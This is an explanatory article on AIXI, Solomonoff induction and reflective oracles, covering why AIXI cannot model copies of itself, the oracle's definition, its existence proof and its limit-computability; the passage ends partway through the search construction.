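# Reflective oracles for AIXI-style agents: modelling environments that contain copies of the agent, and the limits set by computational complexity

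## Why can AIXI not model an environment that contains another AIXI?

Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI in 2000 as a mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent. The agent initially knows only that some program could generate its environment. It learns from what it observes and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Theorists use AIXI as a standard for what general intelligence would be with unlimited computing power, but no real computer can run it because its definition depends on quantities that no program can compute. AIXI considers only environments that a program could generate, and since AIXI itself is not a program, none of those environments can contain a second AIXI.

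A real agent, unlike AIXI, cannot be more powerful than the world it is in, and that world may contain other reasoners just as capable (*New papers on reflective oracles and agents*, MIRI, 2015). An agent that is part of the environment it reasons about is called an embedded agent. In 2015, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, proposed fixing AIXI's limitation with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that may consult the same device.

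### Programs as hypotheses

AIXI learns by Solomonoff induction, a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. The task is to predict the next bit of a sequence. The hypotheses are all the programs for one fixed universal computer, and each program amounts to the conjecture that the sequence is its output. A program p that is |p| bits long gets the weight 2^−|p|, which is the chance that a run of fair coin flips spells out exactly that program. Solomonoff's prior, M, gives a string x the combined weight of the programs whose output begins with x:

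M(x) = Σ 2^−|p|, summed over every program p whose output starts with x

The predicted probability of a 1 after x is then M(x1)/M(x). Suppose only three programs agree with the bits so far, one 3 bits long and two 5 bits long. Their weights are 1/8, 1/32 and 1/32. If the short program continues with a 1 and both longer ones with a 0, the predicted probability of a 1 is 2/3. Infinitely many programs actually agree with the bits at every stage, but the arithmetic is the same.

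*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2017) explains why this works so well. Every hypothesis ν in the class has a positive constant w(ν) such that M(x) ≥ w(ν)·ν(x) for all strings x. M is therefore a dominant mixture, meaning that no hypothesis ν ever gives the data more than 1/w(ν) times the probability M gives them, however long the data run. Solomonoff's convergence theorem depends on this property. If the data come from a computable probability distribution μ, the expected squared errors of M's predictions, added up over all time, total at most about 0.35 times K(μ), the length in bits of the shortest program for μ. Because this total is finite, the errors must tend to zero.

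Some programs print a few bits and then run forever without printing another. No general method can filter them out beforehand, because it would also solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether an arbitrary program ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this. If one of the 5-bit programs in the example above stops printing but keeps running, the predictor gives 2/3 to a 1 and 1/6 to a 0, and the remaining 1/6 goes to neither. A probability assignment that can lose weight in this way is called a semimeasure. It satisfies ν(x) ≥ ν(x0) + ν(x1), whereas a probability measure satisfies this with equality.

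Solomonoff induction uses a class of semimeasures that is larger than the class of computable measures and that a program can list. Mixing only computable measures would avoid any leak, but no program can list all the computable measures and nothing else, as Kusum (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*.

### How AIXI chooses an action

An agent also acts, so the hypotheses have to cover the effects of its actions. At each step t the agent performs an action a_t and receives a percept e_t, which consists of an observation and a reward r_t between 0 and 1. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each next percept, given the history of actions and percepts. AIXI forms a mixture ξ of all the environments in its class, with a weight for each environment ν proportional to 2^−K(ν). It then looks ahead to some horizon m and takes the action a_t that attains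 the first maximum in

max over a_t, Σ over e_t, … , max over a_m, Σ over e_m, of (r_t + … + r_m) · ξ(e_1…e_m ‖ a_1…a_m)

The calculation works backwards from the horizon. At the last step, it averages over the percepts, which the agent does not control, and keeps the best action. It then repeats this one step earlier, and so on back to the present. With two actions, two percepts and ten steps, there are more than a million futures to score. The search is still finite, so a computer could do it if it had the values of ξ. If the horizon is infinite, discounting later rewards keeps the total reward finite.

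*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen, presses buttons and has no reason to think that the game is running him. Nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite AIXI's policy, the rule by which it turns histories into actions. This may be acceptable as a simplification. The computational obstacle is harder to accept, and stating it requires finer distinctions than computable and uncomputable.

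### Degrees of computability

The definitions here follow Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*.

- A quantity is estimable if a program can return it to any precision chosen in advance. Example: the square root of 2.
- It is lower semicomputable if a program can produce rising estimates that converge to it, with no sign of how far there is still to go. Example: M(x), which one approaches by running all programs in parallel and adding 2^−|p| whenever another one prints x.
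- It is limit-computable if a program's guesses converge to it, possibly after going up and down, with no known time by which they are accurate. Example: the prediction M(x1)/M(x), a ratio of two numbers that both keep rising.

Every estimable quantity (Wyeth and colleagues' term for what many authors call "computable") is lower semicomputable, and every lower semicomputable quantity is limit-computable. Limit-computable quantities are the broadest class that an ordinary computer can approximate, using a program that can be stopped at any moment for its current guess. Leike and Hutter (2015) argue in *On the Computability of AIXI* that an ideal agent that is not even limit-computable would be useless as a guide to practical research.

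AIXI's environments are the lower semicomputable ones, but its predictions about them are only limit-computable. The agent's beliefs are therefore already a level harder to compute than the environments they describe, which raises the question of whether a cleverer construction could make them easier to compute.

### The diagonal argument

For ordinary programs the answer is no, and the proof is short. Take any program p that reads the bits so far and predicts the next one. Legg, in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, defines a sequence that defeats it. Let the first bit be the opposite of what p predicts from the empty string. Let the second be the opposite of what p predicts after the first, and continue in this way:

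x₁ = 1 − p(empty string), x₂ = 1 − p(x₁), x₃ = 1 − p(x₁x₂), …

The predictor p is wrong at every step, yet the sequence is computable, because a program can generate it by running p and flipping each prediction. That program is longer than p by only a constant. For example, suppose p first guesses 0 and then always repeats the last bit it saw. The sequence is then 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, a very simple pattern, but p gets every bit wrong.

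A predictor that outputs probabilities or guesses at random does no better. The environment simulates the predictor, estimates the probability it assigns to a 1, and outputs the bit with the lower estimated probability. The environment may pick the wrong bit when the two probabilities are almost equal, but then both are close to one half. The predictor never gives the actual bit a probability significantly above one half, so it does hardly better than a coin toss, even though a deterministic program generates the sequence.

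Legg concludes that a program that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of roughly n or more, and that some programs only slightly more complex than n can do this. Flipping a bit takes almost no computation, so the same reasoning applies to predictors and sequences with limits on their running time.

Leike and Hutter extend the argument from predictors to agents. Suppose that some program computed AIXI's policy. Then the following environment, μ, would be computable too. It gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and a reward of 1 at every step from the first deviation onwards. Since μ is computable, it has some positive weight w in AIXI's mixture. When AIXI acts in μ, it learns to predict the rewards that its own behaviour brings, so as the zeros accumulate, the value it expects from the future (on a scale where 1 stands for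 full reward at every step) sinks towards 0 and at some point drops below w. But μ assigns probability 1 to all of those zeros, so the evidence cannot have pushed its weight below w, and under μ a deviation brings a reward of 1 at every step from then on. The expected value of deviating is therefore at least w, which is more than AIXI expects from its best option. This is a contradiction, so no program computes AIXI's policy, whichever universal computer is chosen.

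### How the uncomputable agent escapes

One can define a troublesome sequence for Solomonoff induction as well, by always taking the bit to which M assigns the lower probability. No program prints this sequence. If one did, the convergence theorem would imply that M comes to predict it with near certainty, but by construction M never assigns more than one half to any of its bits. The sequence is therefore outside the hypothesis class, and the theorem does not apply to it. Solomonoff induction avoids the diagonal argument only because no environment in its hypothesis class can compute M.

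AIXI is likewise harder to compute than the environments in its class, so it cannot model an environment that contains another AIXI. In such an environment, the agent's actions determine the second AIXI's percepts, and the second AIXI's actions return to the agent as observations. There is always a next percept, so the environment is a proper measure, and the probabilities of the possible next percepts add up to one. This makes the environment estimable if it is lower semicomputable, because subtracting the rising estimates for all the other percepts from one gives a falling estimate for the percept of interest, and its rising and falling estimates converge on the true probability. If the environment were in AIXI's class, a program could therefore work out what the second AIXI does, which Leike and Hutter's theorem rules out. The environment is thus outside the class, so AIXI gives it zero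 prior weight, and no amount of experience can change that.

Leike and Hutter remark that Bayesian agents such as AIXI typically function well only if the true environment is among their hypotheses. They call this a rather weak assumption because the hypothesis class is so large. That seems fair for an agent alone in a computable world, but the assumption fails when the environment contains another AIXI, a case that a theory of several ideal agents has to cover. Wyeth and Hutter call such cases unrealizable, meaning that the history is generated by a process outside the hypothesis class, and they find it hard to give any useful guarantee for them.

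When no program generates the environment, AIXI can lose predictive ability as well as its guarantees. Kusum cites a result of Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane on sequences in which every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, while no program generates the odd-numbered bits. M can fail to learn this simple copying rule because no program generates the sequence as a whole. A version of M that rescales its probabilities to sum to one does learn rules of this sort. An agent outside its guarantees may therefore miss a pattern that a person would see at once, but it may also do reasonably well, so the missing hypothesis alone does not show that AIXI would play badly against its twin.

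### Halting oracles move the problem up a level

A halting oracle is an imaginary device that correctly reports whether any given ordinary program ever stops. A predictor with this oracle could recognise the looping programs that make M uncomputable, and so could compute M's predictions to any precision. But Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015), in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, point out that the predictor is then a machine with a halting oracle, while its hypotheses are still machines without one.

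For the predictor to model others as powerful as itself, its class would have to include machines that use the oracle, and the oracle cannot answer questions about those machines. The forum post *Multibit reflective oracles* traces this to the halting problem. If the oracle could answer, someone could write a machine that asks the oracle whether that same machine will run forever, stops if the answer is yes, and runs forever if the answer is no. Either answer would be false. The larger class requires a stronger oracle, and a predictor with that oracle is again more powerful than anything in the class.

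Kusum states the pattern for any deterministic oracle A. Machines with access to A define a class of lower semicomputable semimeasures. The predictions of the best predictor over this class are limit-computable with A, but in general not computable with it. They become computable with the halting oracle for machines that use A. But the class defined with this new oracle is larger, and its best predictor is in general not computable with the new oracle either. The same happens with each further halting oracle, and the predictor is never among its own hypotheses.

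### How uncomputable AIXI is

Logicians call these numbered stages the arithmetical hierarchy. Δ₁ contains what ordinary programs can compute. Δ₂ contains what is limit-computable, which is the same as what a program with a halting oracle can compute. Δ₃ requires a halting oracle for machines that already have a halting oracle, and so on. Leike and Hutter placed several versions of AIXI in this hierarchy. The table gives their upper bounds for agents with an infinite horizon and discounted rewards.

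| Agent | Exactly optimal | Within ε of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that already knows its computable environment | Δ₂ | Δ₁ |
| AIXI, counting every reward it receives | Δ₃ | Δ₂ |
| AIXI, counting only futures that never end | Δ₄ | Δ₃ |

Exact optimality is one level harder to compute than near-optimality because of ties. Good enough estimates eventually show which of two actions is better if their values differ, but if the values are equal, no finite amount of computing can rule out a tiny difference. An agent that accepts any value within ε of the best doesn't need to settle this. It can estimate each action's value to within ε/2 and take the action with the highest estimate. The tolerance ε can shrink over time at any computable rate, so the agent gives up little value.

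The last row concerns Hutter's original definition of value for an infinite horizon. Environments are semimeasures, so they can end, but his formula counts rewards only in futures that go on forever. Leike and Hutter give an example in which one action yields a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while the other yields a tiny reward and the environment continues with no further reward. The original formula selects the tiny reward. They replaced it with a value that counts every reward the agent receives, which selects the reward of 1. This change also moves the agent down a level in the arithmetical hierarchy, making an AIXI within ε of optimal limit-computable.

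Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI is not limit-computable only for the original definition with an infinite horizon and only for particular universal computers, though the result is often stated without these conditions. For the corrected definition, they show that AIXI is at least as hard as the halting problem, again for particular universal computers, but this does not by itself exclude limit-computability. For every universal computer, they prove the weaker result that AIXI is not computable.

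The approximate agent is easier to compute, but for some universal computers it still does not fit inside AIXI's class. Leike and Hutter construct cases in which every policy within a certain fixed distance of optimal solves the halting problem, so again no program could compute an environment that displayed the choices of such an approximate AIXI, and that environment would be outside the class. An ordinary computer can approach a limit-computable agent, but AIXI's hypotheses are lower semicomputable, which is a stricter requirement.

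### A class that contains the agent

Enlarging the hypothesis class fails as long as this also makes the agent harder to compute. Restricting the agent to an ordinary program fails too, because for any program there is a computable environment that defeats it. An embedded agent needs a class whose machines can compute the mixture over the whole class and use it to choose a good action. An environment containing a copy of the agent would then be another hypothesis with positive weight, and the learning guarantees that follow from dominance would apply to it.

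If such a class contains the predictor, it also contains the environment that outputs whichever bit the predictor assigns lower probability, so deterministic answers lead back to the contradiction. Fallenstein and colleagues avoid this with an oracle that answers questions about machines that use that same oracle, and that may answer at random in borderline cases. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) presents this reflective oracle as the alternative to an infinite hierarchy of ever stronger oracles.

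## What is a reflective oracle, and how does it avoid the liar paradox?

An oracle machine is a program that can flip coins and ask an oracle questions. For a reflective oracle, each question is, roughly, whether a given machine that uses the same oracle outputs 1 with probability above p. The answer is a single bit, which may be random.

Fallenstein and colleagues point out that the diagonal argument also defeats a simpler device without random answers. This device would return whatever bit a program outputs, and either bit if the program runs forever, so it would never have to recognise an endless loop. But a program can ask the device what the program itself will output, and then output the opposite. Such a program always stops, so being free to return either bit for endless loops does not help the device.

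### The two conditions

A query consists of an oracle machine T, an input x (a finite string of bits) and a rational number p between 0 and 1. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, call an oracle reflective if it meets two conditions on every query:

- If T outputs 1 on input x with probability greater than p, the oracle returns 1 with certainty.
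- If T outputs 0 on input x with probability greater than 1 − p, the oracle returns 0 with certainty.

These are T's probabilities when it runs with this same oracle, so the right answers depend partly on the oracle's other answers, and sometimes on the answer in question.

Let a be the probability that T outputs 1 and b the probability that it outputs 0. The oracle must return 1 when p is below a, and 0 when p is above 1 − b. When p is from a to 1 − b, the oracle may return 1, return 0 or choose at random with any odds. The width of this interval is 1 − a − b, the probability that T never gives an answer. If T always answers, the interval shrinks to the single point p = a. For example, if such a T outputs 1 with probability 0.7, the oracle must return 1 for every p below 0.7 and 0 for every p above it, and may return either or randomize when p is exactly 0.7.

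*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) assumes that calls to the oracle are independent, even when they repeat the same question. For each query, the probability s that the oracle returns 1 therefore describes its behaviour completely.

### The liar machine

Let T be a machine that queries the oracle about whether T itself outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, and then outputs the opposite of the answer. T can make a query about itself because, by Kleene's second recursion theorem, one can write a program that has access to its own code.

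T outputs 1 exactly when the oracle returns 0, so if the oracle returns 1 with probability s, T outputs 1 with probability 1 − s. If s is below 1/2, T outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, so the oracle must return 1 with certainty, which contradicts s being below 1/2. If s is above 1/2, T outputs 0 with probability above 1/2, so the oracle must return 0 with certainty, which is also a contradiction. The only remaining possibility is s = 1/2. T then outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and in that case the oracle is allowed to randomize its answer. As *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes, every reflective oracle must return 1 with probability 1/2 on this query.

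The sentence "this sentence is false" is paradoxical because it must be either true or false, and neither fits. The liar machine would be just as paradoxical if s could only be 0 or 1.

Repeating the question does not bring the paradox back. Suppose the machine asks the same question twice and outputs 1 exactly when both answers are 0. It then outputs 1 with probability (1 − s)². By the same reasoning, this probability must equal 1/2, so s is about 0.293.

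The conditions do not determine a unique oracle. If T makes the same query about itself but outputs the answer unchanged, it outputs 1 with probability s, and s = 0, s = 1/2 and s = 1 all satisfy the conditions. Theorems about reflective oracles therefore assume one fixed oracle that all the machines query.

### A machine that contradicts the oracle half the time

The forced answer need not be a fair coin flip. Let T output 1 with probability 1/2, and otherwise ask about itself at p = 0.6 and output the opposite of the answer. Its probability of outputting 1 is

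1/2 + 1/2 · (1 − s) = 1 − s/2

If T's probability, 1 − s/2, were above 0.6, the oracle would have to return 1 with certainty, but s = 1 makes that probability only 0.5. If it were below 0.6, the oracle would have to return 0 with certainty, but s = 0 makes it 1. So 1 − s/2 must equal 0.6, which means the oracle must return 1 with probability 0.8.

The oracle must randomize here only because T's probability of outputting 1 can fall on either side of the threshold, depending on the answer. If T asks about p = 0.4 instead, it outputs 1 with probability at least 0.5 whatever the oracle returns. The oracle then returns 1 with certainty, and T outputs 1 with probability 0.5. No paradox arises, even though T still asks about itself and contradicts the answer.

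### Machines that may never answer

Now let T ignore the oracle, output 1 with probability 0.3, output 0 with probability 0.4, and loop forever otherwise. The oracle must return 1 for p below 0.3 and 0 for p above 0.6, but it may return either value for p from 0.3 to 0.6.

The simplest way to use this freedom is to pick one cutoff q from 0.3 to 0.6, and to return 1 for every p below q and 0 for every p above it. The oracle then treats T as a machine that outputs 1 with probability q and 0 with probability 1 − q. This full distribution is the completion of T. It shares out the probability of 0.3 that T loses by looping:

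- q = 0.3 gives all of it to the output 0.
- q = 0.45 splits it evenly.
- q = 0.6 gives all of it to the output 1.

Rescaling the two probabilities to sum to one would give q = 3/7, or about 0.43, which is also in the range, but the definition gives no reason to prefer it. A result of Wyeth and colleagues on extending partly specified oracles implies that every value from 0.3 to 0.6 belongs to some reflective oracle. T consults no oracle, so its behaviour doesn't depend on the oracle's answers about it. One can therefore choose these answers first and the rest of the oracle afterwards.

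The completion gives each output at least as much probability as the machine itself does. It depends on the machine and not just on the machine's output probabilities, so an oracle may complete two machines differently even if both output 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 with probability 0.4.

To machines that use the oracle, a completed machine looks like one that always answers. With q = 0.45, the oracle answers questions about T, at every p other than 0.45, as it would for a machine that never loops and outputs 1 with probability 0.45. Its answers therefore need not reveal whether T loops, which no halting oracle could determine for the machines that use it.

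### Recovering a probability by binary search

Each oracle answer is one bit, but a machine can use a series of them to estimate a probability to any precision. Suppose that T always outputs a bit, and that the bit is 1 with probability 0.7. To estimate this probability, a second machine starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and repeatedly asks the oracle about the midpoint, keeping the upper half if the answer is 1 and the lower half if it is 0.

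| p in the query | Answer | The probability lies between |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 and 1 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 and 0.75 |
| 0.625 | 1 | 0.625 and 0.75 |
| 0.6875 | 1 | 0.6875 and 0.75 |
| 0.71875 | 0 | 0.6875 and 0.71875 |
| 0.703125 | 0 | 0.6875 and 0.703125 |

Each query halves the interval, so ten queries bring its width below 0.001. If T sometimes loops, the search instead finds the cutoff q, which determines the completion.

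As Wyeth and colleagues stress, the search never runs T itself and uses only T's description, which it passes to the oracle. Running T could take forever, whereas the search reaches any chosen precision after a known number of queries. Any machine with the oracle can therefore estimate the completed probabilities.

A query can fall exactly on the cutoff. If the probability were 0.625, this would happen at the third query in the table, and the oracle could return either bit. If it returned 1, the search would continue between 0.625 and 0.75, every later answer would be 0, and the search would converge to 0.625 from above. If it returned 0, the search would continue between 0.5 and 0.625 and converge from below. The limit is correct either way, but no finite number of answers can establish that the probability is exactly 0.625. Wyeth and colleagues connect this to the liar paradox, because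 a machine that could determine its own probability exactly could contradict it.

The same answers allow a machine to imitate T without any risk of looping. Fallenstein and colleagues describe the following procedure for their version of Solomonoff induction. Ask the oracle about p = 0.5 and flip a fair coin. If the coin shows heads, output the oracle's answer and stop. If it shows tails, move to 0.25 or 0.75 as in the binary search, and repeat. The answers in the table, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, are the first binary digits of 0.7. The procedure outputs the first answer with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4, the third with probability 1/8 and so on, so its total probability of outputting 1 is

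1/2 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 0.7

The procedure needs two queries on average and stops with probability 1. Every completion is therefore the output distribution of some oracle machine that stops with probability 1. Such distributions are called reflective-oracle-computable.

### Why such an oracle exists

Each example involved only one machine, and a little algebra gave a consistent answer. A reflective oracle has to satisfy the conditions for all machines at once, including machines that query it about each other. Fallenstein and colleagues prove in their paper on game theory that such an oracle exists.

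The proof uses two infinite tables of numbers between 0 and 1. The *query* table gives, for every machine T and every p, the probability that the oracle returns 1. The *eval* table gives, for every machine, the probability of outputting 1 that the oracle assigns to it. A machine here includes its input and everything on its working tapes, so after one step of computation it counts as a different machine with its own entry.

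At the start, the numbers can be anything, and the two tables may contradict each other. The proof maps each pair of tables to a set of corrected pairs. The corrected *query* table compares *eval*(T) with p:

- If *eval*(T) > p, the new entry is 1.
- If *eval*(T) < p, the new entry is 0.
- If *eval*(T) = p, the new entry may be any number from 0 to 1.

The corrected *eval* table looks one step ahead:

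- If T stops and outputs 1, the new entry is 1. If it stops and outputs 0, the new entry is 0. For any other output, the entry may be anything.
- If T performs an ordinary step and becomes N, the new entry is *eval*(N).
- If T flips a coin, the new entry is the average of *eval* for the two machines that it may become, weighted by their probabilities.
- If T puts a question to the oracle, the new entry is s · *eval*(N₁) + (1 − s) · *eval*(N₀). Here s is the entry for that question in the *query* table, and T becomes N₁ after the answer 1 and N₀ after the answer 0.

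A fixed point is a pair of tables that belongs to its own set of corrected pairs. At a fixed point, the *query* table describes a reflective oracle. By induction on n, *eval*(T) is at least the probability that T outputs 1 within n steps, and at most one minus the probability that it outputs 0 within n steps. This holds for every n, so *eval*(T) lies between a and 1 − b, where a and b are the probabilities that T outputs 1 and 0. The oracle therefore meets both conditions. It returns 1 when p is below a, because p is then also below *eval*(T), and it returns 0 when p is above 1 − b, because p is then also above *eval*(T). A machine that steps from a state N back to N forever only has to satisfy *eval*(N) = *eval*(N), which is true for any number, so looping leaves the oracle free.

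To prove that a fixed point exists, Fallenstein and colleagues use Ky Fan's infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. The proof is closely related to the proof that games have Nash equilibria. As the theorem requires, the tables form a space that is compact and convex, where convex means that it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. Each set of corrected pairs must be non-empty, closed and convex. The mapping must also have a closed graph, which means that if a sequence of pairs converges and a sequence of corrections to them also converges, the limit of the corrections must be a permitted correction to the limit of the pairs.

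The theorem applies because the oracle is allowed to randomise. If *eval*(T) falls towards p from above along a sequence of tables, the corrected answer is always 1, so the closed graph requires that 1 be permitted when *eval*(T) = p. If *eval*(T) rises towards p from below, the corrected answer is always 0, so 0 must be permitted as well. Convexity then requires that every probability in between be permitted. An oracle limited to definite answers would have the set {0, 1} at this point, which is not convex, so the theorem would not apply.

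A graph can show the whole argument for the liar machine. The horizontal axis is the oracle's current s, and the vertical axis is its corrected value. The corrected value is 1 when s is below 1/2 and 0 when s is above 1/2. At s = 1/2, every value is permitted, so a vertical line joins the two levels. A fixed point is a point where the graph meets the diagonal, on which both values are equal. The vertical line crosses the diagonal at s = 1/2. Without that line, the graph would jump across the diagonal without meeting it.

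Fallenstein's earlier forum post *Multibit reflective oracles* contains a similar proof for a related oracle. Cole Wyeth commented there that checking the closed-graph condition with sequences is valid only if the space has a suitable notion of distance. The space has one because there are only countably many machines and thresholds, so the proof can be repaired in a few lines.

The proof gives no way to find the oracle, and Leike and colleagues note that the proof relies on the axiom of choice. They give another construction that produces a limit-computable oracle.

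### One cutoff or a range of random answers

The oracles from this proof have a single cutoff for each machine and input, namely *eval*(T). Wyeth and colleagues call such an oracle a step reflective oracle, because its answers drop from 1 to 0 in one step as p rises. Kusum builds the cutoff into the definition. For every T and x there must be a q with

P(T outputs 1) ≤ q ≤ 1 − P(T outputs 0)

such that the oracle returns 1 for every p below q and 0 for every p above q, and it may randomise only at p = q.

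Wyeth and colleagues credit this strict definition to *Reflective Oracles*, the 2015 paper on game theory. The paper's proof constructs an oracle that meets the definition, but the paper's stated conditions are looser. Its main definition covers only machines that stop with probability 1, which automatically have a single cutoff. For machines that may loop, it states the same two conditions as Leike and colleagues, which don't require a single cutoff.

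Leike and colleagues deliberately leave the oracle's answers unconstrained from p = a to p = 1 − b. In that range the oracle may randomise at many values of p, and it may return 0 at one value and 1 at a higher one. For the machine that outputs 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 with probability 0.4, suppose the oracle flips a fair coin at p = 0.5 and returns 1 at every other p from 0.3 to 0.6. The looser definition permits this, but the strict one does not. Under the strict definition, returning 1 at p = 0.55 would put the cutoff at 0.55 or higher, so the oracle would have to return 1 at p = 0.5 as well.

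Binary search on this oracle gives different results on different runs. If the coin flip at 0.5 returns 1, later answers lead the search to 0.6. If it returns 0, the search converges to 0.5 from below. Leike and colleagues therefore define the completed probability of a 1 as the average of the limits, which is 0.55 here. A single search cannot find this average, but a second search can if it queries the oracle about a machine that runs the first search and samples a bit accordingly. That machine outputs 1 with probability 0.55 and stops with probability 1. The oracle can therefore randomize its answers about the machine only at 0.55, so the second search converges to 0.55.

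For single bits, the looser definition requires an extra layer of search but still produces a full distribution. According to Wyeth and colleagues, it makes the proof of limit-computability slightly simpler. Its main drawback is that it does not extend easily to machines with more than two possible outputs.

### Longer outputs and larger alphabets

The earliest version of the oracle returned 0 to any question about a machine that might fail to halt with some oracle (jessicata, 2015, in *Forum Digest*). A Solomonoff-style mixture runs a randomly chosen program, which may loop, so this oracle would return 0 to every question about the mixture, whatever the mixture predicted. Using the oracle for prediction therefore required workarounds.

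*Multibit reflective oracles*, posted in January 2015, removed the need for them. Its machines write bits in order on an output tape and cannot erase them. A query tests whether a machine's output begins with a given string with probability above p. If the machine stops writing, the oracle behaves as if the machine had continued forever with bits from some fixed distribution. For example, if a machine writes 10 and then hangs, the oracle must give strings that begin with 10 a total probability of 1, but it may divide this between 100 and 101 in any way. This makes the mixture very simple to define. It is a machine that picks another machine at random and runs it, and the oracle supplies any missing bits.

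Multi-bit oracles are convenient but no more powerful than single-bit ones. Fallenstein reports that one can build a multi-bit oracle from a single-bit one, although the construction takes three tricks. A later post made most of this unnecessary by redefining a hypothesis as a machine that receives the bits so far as its input x and outputs only the next bit, rather than one that writes a whole sequence. Single-bit queries then give the probability of each next bit, and multiplying these gives the probability of a longer string. If the next-bit probabilities along the string 101 are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5, the string has probability 0.2.

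An agent's actions and percepts may have more than two values. Leike and colleagues encode percepts as strings of bits and limit the agent to two actions. Wyeth and colleagues instead extend the oracle to any finite alphabet. A query now also names a symbol, and asks whether the machine outputs that symbol with probability above p. Applying the old conditions to each symbol separately would not be enough. If a machine with three possible outputs always loops, those conditions would allow a cutoff of 0.5 for each of them, and the three "probabilities" would add up to 1.5. The new definition therefore requires, for every machine and input, one cutoff per symbol such that

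- each cutoff is at least the probability that the machine outputs the symbol, and
- the cutoffs add up to exactly 1.

Suppose a machine outputs the symbols A, B and C with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, and otherwise loops. The oracle has the remaining 0.4 to distribute among the symbols. For instance, it could set their cutoffs at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and a separate binary search for each symbol would recover these values. A's cutoff could be as high as 0.6, but only if those of B and C stayed at 0.3 and 0.1.

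The main change to the existence proof is that each entry of *eval* is now a probability distribution over the symbols instead of a single number. An average of distributions is also a distribution, so the corrected tables stay within a convex, compact space, and the fixed-point theorem applies as before.

Wyeth and colleagues also cover machines of different types, such as an agent that outputs actions and an environment that outputs percepts. They use a single oracle for both types, because separate oracles would each have to answer questions about machines that use the other, which would not work. The single oracle's cutoffs add up to 1 separately for the actions and for the percepts. If a machine that should output an action outputs a percept symbol instead, the oracle treats this like an endless loop and divides the probability among the actions.

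## How hard is a reflective oracle to compute?

The fixed-point proof gives no way to find a reflective oracle. Wyeth and colleagues recall that, from this proof alone, the oracle's completed probabilities might have been outside the arithmetical hierarchy. In 2016, Leike and colleagues proved that at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable, which means an ordinary program can make guesses that converge to the oracle's probability of returning 1 on each query. That oracle is at level Δ₂ of the hierarchy, the same level as the predictions of Solomonoff induction. According to Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Fallenstein sketched the proof and Leike developed it.

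### Partial oracles

A program can list all queries (T, x, p) as q₁, q₂, q₃ and so on. A k-partial oracle covers only the first k queries. It gives each one a probability of returning 1, which must be a multiple of 2^−k. At k = 2, for example, the allowed values are 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1.

In general, there are 2^k + 1 possible values for each query, so there are (2^k + 1)^k different k-partial oracles.

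| k | Values per query | k-partial oracles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 25 |
| 3 | 9 | 729 |
| 5 | 33 | about 39 million |
| 10 | 1,025 | about 1.3 × 10^30 |

Leike and colleagues write that there are exactly two 1-partial oracles, and Wyeth and colleagues repeat this in 2025. Under their definition there are three, because the single answer can be 0, 1/2 or 1. The error doesn't affect the proof, which only requires the number at each level to be finite, but a search that follows the proof should also be able to start from 1/2.

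### The finite check

Most partial oracles contradict themselves, and a program can detect some of the contradictions by running machines against them. It runs a machine T with a k-partial oracle under these rules:

- T runs for at most k steps.
- If T asks one of the first k queries, and the partial oracle's value for it is v, T receives the answer 1 with probability v − 2^−k and the answer 0 with probability 1 − v − 2^−k (or with probability zero where these are negative). Otherwise the run ends without output.
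- If T asks any later query, the run ends without output.

For example, if v = 5/8 at k = 3, T receives a 1 with probability 1/2 and a 0 with probability 1/4, and the run is cut off with probability 1/4.

These rules can only lower the probability that T outputs a given bit. The restricted run therefore gives lower bounds on T's output probabilities with any full oracle whose answers are all within 2^−k of the partial oracle's values.

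A k-partial oracle passes the check if it meets the two reflective conditions on its k queries, with these lower bounds in place of the true probabilities. For example, if T outputs 1 with probability above p in the restricted run, the oracle's value for (T, x, p) must be 1. The check takes finite time because each run has at most k steps, and each step branches at most two ways, on a coin flip or an oracle answer.

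The liar machine outputs the opposite of the oracle's answer about it. If k is large enough to cover the machine's query and to let it finish, only 1/2 and its two neighbours on the grid pass the check. With the value v, the machine outputs 1 with probability 1 − v − 2^−k. If v is below 1/2 − 2^−k, this probability exceeds 1/2, so v would have to be 1, which is a contradiction. Values above 1/2 + 2^−k fail in the same way. At k = 20, the three values that pass are all within a millionth of 1/2.

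The margin of 2^−k comes from the 2025 paper. Leike and colleagues subtract only half as much, which breaks a later step of their proof, where a machine's probability of receiving each answer must never fall from one level to the next. For example, with the smaller margin, a value of 1/2 at k = 2 gives the answer 1 with probability 3/8. The value may then move to 3/8 at k = 3, which lowers the probability to 5/16. With the margin of 2^−k, the probability is 1/4 at both levels. The 2025 paper is a fuller version of the 2016 one. According to its announcement, *New Paper on Reflective Oracles & Grain of Truth Problem*, it had not yet appeared in a journal.

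### Searching for a consistent oracle

The program searches for a sequence of partial oracles, one at each level, that all pass the check. To move from level k to level k + 1, it adds a value for the next query and either keeps each old value or moves it up or down by 2^−(k+1), staying between 0 and 1. The resulting partial oracle is called an extension.

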